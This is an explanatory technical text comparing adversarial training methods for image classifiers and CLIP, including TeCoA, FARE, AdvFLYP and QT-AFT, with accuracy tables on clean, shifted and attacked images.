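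A misleading cue can improve robust accuracy as long as it also predicts the class in the test data. Moayeri and colleagues tinted most CIFAR-10 images of five classes slightly red and most images of the other five slightly green. Accuracy under attack on test images with the same tints rose as the tinting became more consistent. Robust accuracy on the training distribution therefore cannot show whether the network relies on the object.

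### How much clean and robust accuracy carry over

An attacker may also alter images that already come from a different source than the training data. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the accuracy of 706 networks on such images, with and without an attack. They used four natural shifts and 15 corruptions for each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and gave the two groups equal weight in the overall score. Because this required 80 evaluations per network, they replaced AutoAttack with a much faster attack that gave similar results.

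On shifted data, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 27 points for ImageNet networks trained at 4/255. The table lists some of the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Training | Clean, original data | Clean, shifted data | Robust, original data | Robust, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast single-step (Wong and colleagues) | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |
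| TRADES | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| Unlabelled images (Carmon and colleagues) | 89.6% | 71.5% | 59.8% | 36.7% |
| HAT | 88.1% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 35.1% |
| Generated images (Wang and colleagues, 2023) | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |

Between the first and last rows, clean accuracy rises by 9.9 points on the original data and 11.1 on shifted data. Robust accuracy rises by 27.4 points on the original data but only 19.1 on shifted data. Li and colleagues conclude that better robustness brings diminishing returns under shift. However, the last network keeps a larger share of its robust accuracy on shifted data than the first does (63% compared with 58%). It loses more points partly because its robust accuracy on the original data is higher.

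For most shifts, a straight line predicts a network's clean accuracy on new data from its clean accuracy on the original data, and the same is true of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, one kind of accuracy on the original data is almost useless for predicting the other kind on new data, because networks trade the two off differently, so a developer has to measure both. The straight-line predictions are less reliable for noise, fog, contrast and some of the harder natural shifts. HAT, for example, lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

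Li and colleagues extend these lines to a hypothetical network with 100% robust accuracy on the original data, and predict that its robust accuracy would be at most 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 data and 43% on shifted ImageNet data. A ten-point gain in robust accuracy on the original ImageNet images would raise robust accuracy on foggy ones by only about one point. These limits assume that the lines continue far beyond the networks used to fit them, so a different training method could exceed the limits. The CIFAR-10 limit may also be too high, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked images no longer show the labelled object.

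Training a classifier to handle image corruptions does not also make it secure against attacks. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with Kireev and colleagues' method had 94.7% accuracy on clean data and 80.3% on shifted data, compared with 64.6% on shifted data for a similar network after standard adversarial training. However, its robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 0.1%, compared with 49.4% for the other network. A small perturbation budget can therefore be a good choice for handling camera noise without fog but a bad one for defending against an attacker.

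Li and colleagues also tested the networks on attacks not used in training. Robustness to one ℓ∞ budget predicted robustness to other budgets and norms fairly well, but for CIFAR-10 networks it did not predict robustness to small spatial distortions. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that small changes to a network's architecture improved robustness to unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

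### Retraining a robust network for a new task

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that adversarially trained networks often transfer to other tasks at least as well as standard networks, despite their lower ImageNet accuracy. Lower ImageNet accuracy normally predicts worse transfer. They trained networks on ImageNet with and without ℓ2 attacks, then adapted them to 12 classification tasks, either by training only a new final layer (fixed-feature transfer) or by updating every weight (full-network transfer). They measured accuracy on unaltered images.

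| Task | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, robust | Full, ordinary | Full, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
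| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |

With a frozen network, the average gain from robust training was 5.2 points, but more than half of the total came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the median gain was 2.7 points. When training updated the whole network, the average gain fell to 0.8 points, and two tasks did slightly worse. Robust networks were also better starting points for detecting and outlining objects in photographs.

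Salman and colleagues chose the best budget for each task, using separate training runs for the choice and the final score. This guards against picking a lucky run, but a developer who had to fix the budget in advance could gain less. The best ℓ2 budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and about a tenth as large for the other tasks. A budget of 3, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image, changes each colour value by about two brightness steps.

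Salman and colleagues suggest that the best perturbation budget depends on how fine the differences between classes are. Enlarging a CIFAR image from 32 to 224 pixels wide turns each pixel into about 49, which makes the differences between images about seven times as large in the ℓ2 norm. A network can then ignore larger perturbations without missing what separates the classes. When they shrank the images of all 12 tasks to CIFAR size and enlarged them again, the effect of the budget became similar across tasks. They regard this as support for the idea but not proof, because resolution is only a rough measure of fine detail.

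One architecture scored 73.66% on ImageNet after ordinary training and 56.78% after adversarial training with a budget of 3, yet the robust version was more accurate on CIFAR-10 after full-network transfer, at 97.27% against 96.08%. Among robust networks with this budget, however, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also transferred better. Salman and colleagues therefore think that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, although training for one tends to reduce the other.

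It is less clear why robustness helps, and Salman and colleagues leave the question open. A robust network's internal features respond more to patterns that people can see, and researchers can roughly reconstruct an image from them. Such features may be more useful for other tasks than fragile patterns specific to ImageNet. The results for frozen networks fit this idea, because a new final layer can only reweight the features it receives, while full training can replace unsuitable ones.

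*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) also found that the best choice of pre-training depends on the amount of retraining, although it studied adversarial fine-tuning and scored networks on attacked, corrupted and clean images. It compared 40 pre-trained networks on six tasks with little training data. Adversarially pre-trained networks did best when fine-tuning was short or limited to the final layer. When all weights were trained for 50 passes through the data, networks with ordinary supervised pre-training on large datasets often did better. The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial pre-training, because the robust networks were all pre-trained on the standard ImageNet dataset, while some of the others were pre-trained on much larger datasets. The paper also found limited benefit from robust pre-training in larger networks, whereas Salman and colleagues found that transfer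 accuracy kept rising as robust networks became wider.

Training data for the new task help only if they resemble the images the network will be tested on. The Waterbirds networks also received a new final layer and thousands of labelled examples, but training on those examples made the layer rely on the background. Adversarial training is most likely to raise accuracy on new data when the perturbation budget is small compared with the details that separate the classes, the shift leaves broad patterns and backgrounds intact, and labelled examples let a new final layer adapt. A zero-shot test of CLIP provides no labelled examples that could correct the damage from adversarial fine-tuning.

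## How CLIP is adversarially fine-tuned, and what it loses

CLIP classifies unaltered images well but has almost no resistance to attack. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked one of its larger versions on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. At a budget of 2/255, which they describe as completely imperceptible, its accuracy was 0.1% on one dataset and 0.0% on the rest. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that even at half that budget, AutoAttack reduces CLIP's average accuracy over 14 datasets from 62.03% to 0.05%.

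PGD works on CLIP without modification because the image's similarity to each class sentence serves as an output score. An attacker can use PGD to perturb the image until it is most similar to the sentence for a wrong class.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Double Visual Defense* that adversarial training from the start would often add 5 to 10 times more computation to CLIP's already compute-intensive training, so most developers fine-tune the finished model instead. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned for two epochs (full runs through the dataset) on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, with ten attack steps per image. Each image required 11 passes through the network per epoch, for a total of about 28 million passes. OpenAI's original training ran for 32 epochs on 400 million images, or 12.8 billion passes, so the adversarial phase used only about 0.2% as much computation.

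Constrained adversarial fine-tuning here means short adversarial training on a small dataset, often with a penalty that keeps the model near its original state. The two standard methods are TeCoA and FARE, which *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses as its main baselines.

### TeCoA: matching attacked images to class names

Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). It trains only the image encoder:

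1. Compute the sentence vectors for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, as in zero-shot classification, and keep them fixed.
2. For each training image, use PGD to find a perturbation that makes the image vector less similar to the sentence for its own class, relative to the other sentences.
3. Update the image encoder so that the attacked image matches the right sentence again.

Let z be the attacked image, y its class, and f_k(z) the similarity between its vector and the sentence for class k, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The loss is

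$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{e^{f_y(z)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000} e^{f_k(z)}}$$

This is standard adversarial training with CLIP's sentence vectors in place of a newly trained final layer. With a new final layer, nothing in the training would keep the image encoder aligned with the text encoder. The survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) credits Mao and colleagues with recognising this problem.

Mao and colleagues also tried visual prompt tuning, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and learns extra values to add to every input. This worked better than updating the encoder when training used no text, but worse with TeCoA's loss. They report that their approach raised robust accuracy by an average of 31 points across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets.

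Schlarmann and colleagues criticise the loss on two grounds. It considers only the sentences for ImageNet classes, so the image encoder can change how it relates images to any other sentence without penalty. It also ignores the length of the image vector. If fine-tuning changes CLIP's original vector from (3, 4) to (6, 8), its angle to every sentence's vector stays the same. The change doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it can disrupt multimodal language models that use the vector's raw values.

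### FARE: staying close to the original features

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor text:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original image encoder and record its vector for the clean image.
2. Use PGD to find the perturbation that moves the vector of the encoder in training as far as possible from the recorded one.
3. Update the encoder to bring the attacked image's vector back towards the recorded one.

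With φ for the encoder in training and φ₀ for the frozen original, the loss for an image x is

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The attacker may leave the image unaltered, so the loss is at least the squared distance between the old and new vectors for the clean image. In the example above, the change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) gives a loss of at least 3² + 4² = 25. Reducing the loss therefore protects the model's clean behaviour as well as making it more robust. TRADES also pulls a network's outputs for clean and attacked images together, but both outputs can drift because they come from the network being trained. FARE instead uses the old vector for the clean image as a fixed target.

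Schlarmann and colleagues prove that keeping the vectors close also preserves zero-shot classification. For any sentence t with text vector ψ(t),

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}$$

If fine-tuning moves an image's vector by a tenth of its original length, the image's similarity to any sentence changes by at most 0.2. This limit applies to every class name, including those outside ImageNet. However, it applies to each image separately, and FARE directly keeps the vectors in place only for its training images.

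On 500 clean ImageNet validation images, the average squared distance from the original CLIP's vectors was 292.7 for TeCoA and 47.6 for FARE, both trained at 4/255. Under attack at the same budget, the distance from those clean-image vectors was 903.8 for the original CLIP, 335.0 for TeCoA and 81.9 for FARE. The comparison favours FARE, which is trained to minimise this distance, and some of TeCoA's distance may come from harmless changes in vector length. Still, FARE's vectors under attack were closer to the originals than TeCoA's were on clean images.

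### Settings and results at a small budget

The models that later papers usually call TeCoA differ in size and training from Mao and colleagues' original model. CLIP's image encoders include ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14, vision transformers that cut an image into patches 32 and 14 pixels wide, respectively. Mao and colleagues did not train a ViT-L/14, so Schlarmann and colleagues trained one with TeCoA's loss.

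| | Original TeCoA | TeCoA, retrained | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-L/14 |
| Training data | ImageNet with labels | ImageNet with labels | ImageNet without labels |
| Epochs | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| PGD steps | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Budget | 1/255 | 2/255 or 4/255 | 2/255 or 4/255 |

To check that the new settings did not disadvantage TeCoA, Schlarmann and colleagues also trained ViT-B/32 models at 1/255 and compared them with the original. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on the 13 other datasets, with attacks at 1/255.

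| ViT-B/32 model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.2% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 0.3% |
| TeCoA, original | 54.6% | 35.8% | 50.3% | 38.2% |
| TeCoA, new settings | 70.3% | 53.2% | 53.1% | 38.2% |
| FARE | 62.1% | 32.9% | 60.5% | 38.0% |

The new training settings raised TeCoA's accuracy on ImageNet, the dataset it was fine-tuned on, by 15.7 points on clean images and 17.4 points under attack. On the other datasets, they raised clean accuracy by only 2.8 points and did not improve robust accuracy. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also uses these settings for TeCoA.

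FARE matched TeCoA's robustness on the other datasets and lost only 3.6 points of clean accuracy there, compared with 11.0 for the retrained TeCoA. Its advantage is less clear against attacks stronger than those in training. At 2/255, FARE's robust accuracy on these datasets was 20.1% and TeCoA's was 26.6%.

The learning rate also affects the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues tried two rates when fine-tuning a ViT-B/32 with FARE at 4/255. The higher rate gave 20.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, against 14.8% for the lower one, but reduced average clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. They chose the lower rate to preserve clean accuracy.

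### What the larger models lose

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the ViT-L/14 versions of TeCoA and FARE on more datasets. They developed neither method, but they have an interest in the result because they propose a rival, ΔCLIP, which they trained adversarially from scratch. They measured clean accuracy on all the images in each dataset, and robust accuracy on 1,000 random images from each, using two attacks from the AutoAttack family for 100 steps.

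ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs of ImageNet classes, selected by researchers because an ordinary classifier misclassified the photographs. Stanford Cars tests recognition of individual car models, and EuroSAT tests recognition of land types in satellite images. The TeCoA and FARE models here were both trained at 4/255, the same budget as the attacks.

| Dataset | CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | FARE, clean | TeCoA, robust | FARE, robust |
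|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 74.9% | 70.8% | 42.5% | 35.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8% | 19.8% | 23.7% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9% | 37.8% | 63.8% | 8.5% | 12.7% |
| EuroSAT | 62.6% | 22.5% | 18.2% | 6.5% | 11.1% |

CLIP's robust accuracy was zero on all four datasets, although for this test Wang, Xie and colleagues used a version of CLIP that takes slightly larger images.

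TeCoA lost 0.6 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet and 51.0 on ImageNet-A, while FARE lost 4.7 points on ImageNet and 47.1 on ImageNet-A. For TeCoA at 2/255, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.5% to 80.1%, so a developer who tested only on ImageNet would conclude that adversarial training had improved the model. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 70.8% to 32.5%.

Part of that improvement comes from labels, because TeCoA had gone through ImageNet's labelled images twice and CLIP had used none. Neither paper includes a CLIP model fine-tuned in the same way on the same labels but without attacks, so we cannot tell how much of TeCoA's gain on ImageNet, or of its losses elsewhere, comes from ordinary fine-tuning.

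The effect of adversarial training is easier to isolate in FARE. Its encoder starts as an exact copy of the original, so without attacks the training loss would be zero from the first step. The original CLIP is therefore effectively the matched clean control, and FARE's 47.1-point drop on ImageNet-A must come from the adversarial part of the training.

However, ImageNet-A is an unusually sensitive test. OpenCLIP, an ordinary CLIP model trained on a different collection of web images, scored 72.8% on ImageNet but only 46.5% on ImageNet-A. Wang, Xie and colleagues note that OpenAI's private training data tends to give its model an advantage on this dataset. Some of the accuracy that fine-tuning removed may therefore have been specific to OpenAI's CLIP.

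Losses on other datasets were smaller but still uneven. Clean accuracy on Caltech-101 fell from 83.3% to 78.4% with TeCoA but rose to 84.7% with FARE. On a dataset of flower species, it fell from 79.2% to 38.4% with TeCoA and 58.0% with FARE. On ObjectNet, the household photographs that Moayeri and colleagues also used, it fell from 68.9% to 39.6% with TeCoA and 43.9% with FARE. Unfamiliar class names cannot fully explain the losses, since the largest was on ImageNet-A, whose classes all belong to ImageNet.

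Both methods also made CLIP worse at matching images with full captions. On COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, the score for finding the right caption for an image fell from 56.4 to 32.9 with TeCoA and to 45.9 with FARE.

### How little of the robustness carries over

TeCoA's robust accuracy was 42.5% on ImageNet but 8.5% on Stanford Cars. Some of this difference reflects its lower clean accuracy on cars, but the share of clean accuracy that remained under attack was also smaller. That share was 57% on ImageNet, 22% on Stanford Cars and 15% on ImageNet-A. For FARE, the shares were 50%, 20% and 11%.

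Splitting the errors on Stanford Cars into natural and boundary errors, as Zhang and colleagues did for TRADES, shows how much FARE's better clean accuracy helps under attack.

| Stanford Cars, trained and attacked at 4/255 | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack | 62.2% | 36.2% |
| Wrong only under attack | 29.3% | 51.1% |
| Right under attack | 8.5% | 12.7% |

FARE's accuracy was 26.0 percentage points higher than TeCoA's on clean images, but only 4.2 points higher on attacked ones. FARE preserved much of CLIP's ability to tell car models apart, but an attacker can still defeat most of what it preserved.

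A low robust score on a task with few classes may reflect no recognition at all. EuroSAT has ten classes, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 10% with or without an attack. FARE's 11.1% is therefore not evidence that it can recognise land types under attack. Robustness to small attacks transferred better to tasks with everyday objects or animals as classes. On Caltech-101, both models had robust accuracy above 60%.

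### How the original figures compare

Schlarmann and colleagues' own results for the 4/255 models agree closely with those of Wang, Xie and colleagues. On Stanford Cars and EuroSAT, the clean and robust scores differ by at most 0.1 points. On ImageNet, the clean scores differ by at most 0.4 points and the robust scores by about two. Schlarmann and colleagues report robust ImageNet scores of 44.3% for TeCoA and 33.3% for FARE. The only large difference is on CIFAR-10, where they report 37.1% robust accuracy for TeCoA and Wang, Xie and colleagues report 29.7%. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 images at their original 32-by-32-pixel size, which gives an attacker fewer values to change and may explain their higher score.

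The agreement makes it unlikely that Wang, Xie and colleagues understated the older methods' results in favour of ΔCLIP. But both papers appear to test the same models, which Schlarmann and colleagues released, so the agreement is not independent evidence about training. They also chose the learning rate through experiments with FARE, so a separate search for TeCoA might have produced a better large model. They did not test on ImageNet-A, so their results cannot confirm the loss there, which was the largest.

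Their results do show how the two methods respond to the training budget. In the next table, "other datasets" again means the average over 13 datasets, and all attacks use a budget of 4/255, whatever the training budget.

| ViT-L/14 model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
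| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

Doubling the perturbation budget used in training lowered each method's clean accuracy on the other datasets by about six points. FARE gained more robustness than TeCoA, 11.9 points compared with 4.9.

FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA in robust accuracy at 4/255 comes from one dataset, PCAM, where the model must decide whether a tissue image contains cancer. Even the original CLIP scores only 52.0% on this binary task. Under attack, FARE scored 50.2% and TeCoA 44.0%, both no better than guessing. Without PCAM, their average robust accuracies are almost identical, at 31.0% and 30.9%. FARE's lead of about seven points in clean accuracy does not depend on PCAM.

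FARE at 4/255 and TeCoA at 2/255 have similar clean accuracies, so comparing them is a better test of whether FARE improves the trade-off. TeCoA has higher clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet, but FARE is higher on both measures on the other datasets, even without PCAM. The better method therefore depends on whether the model will be used on ImageNet classes or new tasks.

In later measurements, FARE also preserves more clean accuracy than TeCoA outside the fine-tuning data. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports average clean accuracies of 62.03% for CLIP, 59.45% for FARE and 51.35% for TeCoA over its 14 datasets. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* reports that clean accuracy on unseen datasets drops by more than 8% for TeCoA and two later methods that also use class names.

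## Why limited fine-tuning gives an uneven balance, and what repairs it

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can damage a pre-trained model even when the images are clean, so TeCoA's drop in accuracy on other datasets could come partly from fine-tuning itself. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024) separates the two causes by fine-tuning CLIP on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, once with clean images and once with attacked ones, using the same loss function. Average clean accuracy over 15 other datasets fell from 64.9% to 52.7% after clean fine-tuning and to 41.3% after adversarial fine-tuning. About half of the total drop therefore came from fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, and the attacks added the rest.

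*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split with TeCoA's loss. Fine-tuning on clean TinyImageNet images lowered average clean accuracy from 59.98% to 54.76%, and fine-tuning with TeCoA lowered it to 46.99%.

The damage from clean fine-tuning depends on the data. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, fine-tuning CLIP on 100,000 ImageNet photographs lowered its average accuracy on 14 other datasets from 62.03% to 60.46%, while fine-tuning it on 100,000 image–text pairs from the web barely changed the average, at 62.14%. On pictures of food, accuracy fell by 5.8 points with the ImageNet data and 0.8 points with the web data.

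Such damage spreads because all images pass through the same weights. A simple encoder might turn an image x, written as a list of numbers scaled to length 1, into a vector by multiplying it by a matrix. A gradient step that moves this image's vector by u also moves the vector of any other image x′ by (x·x′)u, where x·x′ measures the overlap between the two images. If u carries a dog picture's vector towards "a photo of a dog", and a car picture has an overlap of 0.6 with the dog picture, the car's vector moves 60% as far in the same direction. This error remains unless the training set includes cars. Vectors that pre-training had placed correctly relative to one another have now moved by different amounts. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues described this feature distortion in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022).

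Adversarial fine-tuning probably distorts features more because it has to change the model more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that the weights moved away from their original values faster during fine-tuning on attacked images than on clean ones.

### Web images and CLIP's own loss

TeCoA differs from CLIP's original training in its images, text and loss. It trains on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes cover little of what appears in CLIP's original training data. It pairs about 1,280 images with each class phrase. A dog on a beach and a dog of the same breed on a sofa must match the same phrase, so the loss doesn't reward the encoder for retaining information about the beach or the sofa.

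AdvFLYP, the method that *Finetune Like You Pretrain* introduces, instead continues CLIP's original training with attacked images:

1. Take a batch of 256 image–text pairs from a random sample of one million in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and their accompanying text. (CLIP's own training data are not public.)
2. Use PGD-2 with a budget of 1/255 to perturb all 256 images together so that the contrastive loss rises.
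3. Update the image encoder to lower the same loss on the perturbed images, and leave the text encoder unchanged.

With s_ij for the similarity between attacked image i and text j, the loss for a batch of N pairs is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction rewards matching each image to its own text, and the second rewards matching each text to its own image. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar scores. The second fraction compares the images with one another, so perturbing one image changes the loss of the others. PGD therefore has to optimise the whole batch at once.

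The full version adds two penalties. Each compares the new model's response to an attacked image with its own response to the clean image and with the original CLIP's response to the attacked image. The output penalty compares the probabilities the models assign to the batch's texts, and the feature penalty compares the image vectors, scaled to length 1.

The next table compares the full version with TeCoA on all 14 test datasets. Both started from a ViT-B/32 and trained with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget.

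| Dataset | CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | AdvFLYP, clean | TeCoA, robust | AdvFLYP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.05% | 70.60% | 75.76% | 35.39% | 50.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.18% | 40.11% | 46.91% | 17.95% | 25.99% |
| STL-10 (objects) | 96.41% | 91.48% | 92.09% | 74.86% | 78.50% |
| Caltech-101 | 86.19% | 81.31% | 84.40% | 68.34% | 72.47% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.04% | 76.76% | 77.44% | 58.21% | 61.31% |
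| Pets | 87.27% | 82.01% | 83.89% | 59.96% | 59.88% |
| Flowers | 65.62% | 51.63% | 57.67% | 28.90% | 37.81% |
| Food | 83.83% | 55.79% | 69.48% | 25.25% | 37.53% |
| Stanford Cars | 52.13% | 34.12% | 48.10% | 11.83% | 24.61% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 58.87% | 53.29% | 57.26% | 28.63% | 34.44% |
| Country211 (countries) | 15.26% | 8.14% | 11.00% | 2.60% | 3.46% |
| Aircraft | 20.16% | 13.44% | 16.80% | 4.50% | 5.73% |
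| EuroSAT | 38.32% | 26.97% | 24.43% | 13.11% | 11.46% |
| DTD (textures) | 40.11% | 33.30% | 36.54% | 20.85% | 24.95% |
| Average | 62.03% | 51.35% | 55.84% | 32.17% | 37.74% |

AdvFLYP had higher clean accuracy on 13 datasets and higher robust accuracy on 12. Both measures rose by more than 12 points on images of food and car models, which ImageNet covers thinly. The advantage also held against stronger attacks than those used in training, though little robustness remained. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, AdvFLYP averaged 20.35% and TeCoA averaged 16.57%. At 4/255, the averages were 3.98% and 2.49%.

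### Which of the changes matters

AdvFLYP differs from TeCoA in several ways, so comparing them does not show which difference matters. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* also includes versions with fewer changes. For one of these, a separate model wrote a caption of up to 50 words for every ImageNet photograph. All scores below are averages over the same 14 datasets, with AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Images and text | Loss | Clean | Robust |
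|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, class phrases | TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| ImageNet, class phrases | Contrastive | 51.66% | 31.23% |
| ImageNet, class phrases | TeCoA, both penalties | 54.22% | 33.88% |
| ImageNet, generated captions | Contrastive, both penalties | not reported | 36.93% |
| Web pairs | Contrastive | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| Web pairs | Contrastive, output penalty | 53.86% | 37.40% |
| Web pairs | Contrastive, feature penalty | 57.50% | 35.01% |
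| Web pairs | Contrastive, both penalties | 55.84% | 37.74% |

Switching to the contrastive loss did not help while the text remained a class phrase, but a flaw in the test could have hidden a real benefit. In a batch of 256 images from 1,000 equally common classes, more than a fifth of the images share their class with another image. For each of these images, the loss treats the same phrase as both a right and a wrong answer.

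Replacing ImageNet and its class phrases with web image-text pairs, under the same contrastive loss, raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points and robust accuracy by 3.7. This comparison changes both the images and the text, but a version that pairs the ImageNet photographs with captions helps to separate their effects. With both penalties in use, robust accuracy was 33.88% with class phrases, 36.93% with captions of the same photographs and 37.74% with web pairs. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the text alone. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* stresses the value of CLIP's original data distribution, but these figures suggest that richer text matters more, at least for average robustness.

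Web images still helped on some subjects. Robust accuracy on Stanford Cars was 24.61% with web pairs and 19.28% with captioned ImageNet, and on scenes it was 34.44% and 28.96%. Captioned ImageNet did better on pets, at 64.95% against 59.88%, probably because ImageNet contains many dog breeds.

Clean and robust accuracy also rose steadily with the number of web pairs used for training. With 100,000 pairs, the full version of AdvFLYP had 53.66% clean and 31.79% robust accuracy. Using a million pairs raised these by 2.2 and 6.0 points. The smaller run was slightly less robust than TeCoA, which was trained on 1.28 million images, so web data did not make up for a much smaller training set.

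Other changes did not improve the balance. Batches of 512 or 1,024 raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* suggests that two PGD steps produce weaker attacks when perturbing more images together, but does not test this. Training the text encoder as well lowered clean accuracy to 53.81% and robust accuracy to 33.89%.

Training on web data did not repair the largest loss from the previous section, the drop in clean accuracy on ImageNet-A. The original ViT-B/32 had 29.71% accuracy there, and the full version of AdvFLYP, which trains on a million web pairs, had 13.32%. PMG-AFT, which trains on ImageNet with an output penalty, had 12.32%. AdvFLYP also lost 7.3 points on ImageNet, where PMG-AFT gained 2.0. Narrow training data therefore cannot be the main cause of the loss on ImageNet-A, unless a million web pairs are also too few.

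### Captions as a guide to the attack

QT-AFT, the method in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, uses captions to guide the training attacks. An attack guided by the label "dog" only needs to make the image look less like a dog to the encoder, while one guided by a long caption may also disturb how the encoder represents the dog's colour, the grass and the ball. A model that learns to resist the caption-guided attack should preserve more of the image's content in its representation.

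When attacks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs targeted class phrases, the average similarity between image and phrase fell from 0.285 to 0.120, while similarity to a full caption fell only from 0.313 to 0.203. FARE's attack, which uses no text, lowered caption similarity to 0.157. Combining FARE's attack with a caption attack lowered it to 0.091.

QT-AFT keeps FARE's loss and adds a contrastive loss, with a weight of 10, between attacked images and their captions. Its clearest test replaces the caption loss with TeCoA's class-label loss and keeps the ImageNet photographs unchanged. The models below are ViT-B/16s with a budget of 4/255 for both training and AutoAttack. "Other datasets" means the average over 16 datasets.

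| Training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 63.3% | 32.8% | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 50.6% | 20.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE plus labels | 58.0% | 26.9% | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| FARE plus captions (QT-AFT) | 51.9% | 19.6% | 51.6% | 25.8% |

Labels helped more than captions on ImageNet but less on other datasets. With the same training photographs, clean accuracy on Stanford Cars was 27.4% with labels and 40.1% with captions. This is good evidence that class phrases contribute to the uneven balance, although the number of texts compared with each image also differed. The label loss compares each image with 1,000 phrases, while the caption loss compares it with the captions in a batch of 128.

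It is less clear which words in the captions improve robustness. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered average robust accuracy from 25.8% to 24.3%, which *Quality Text, Robust Vision* takes as evidence that descriptions of colour, shape and size help. But captions reduced to their nouns still gave 25.6%. If descriptive words were essential, this version should have shown a similar drop. Differences of about a point may only be variation between runs. The nouns alone name far more of a picture than a class phrase does, which may explain most of the benefit.

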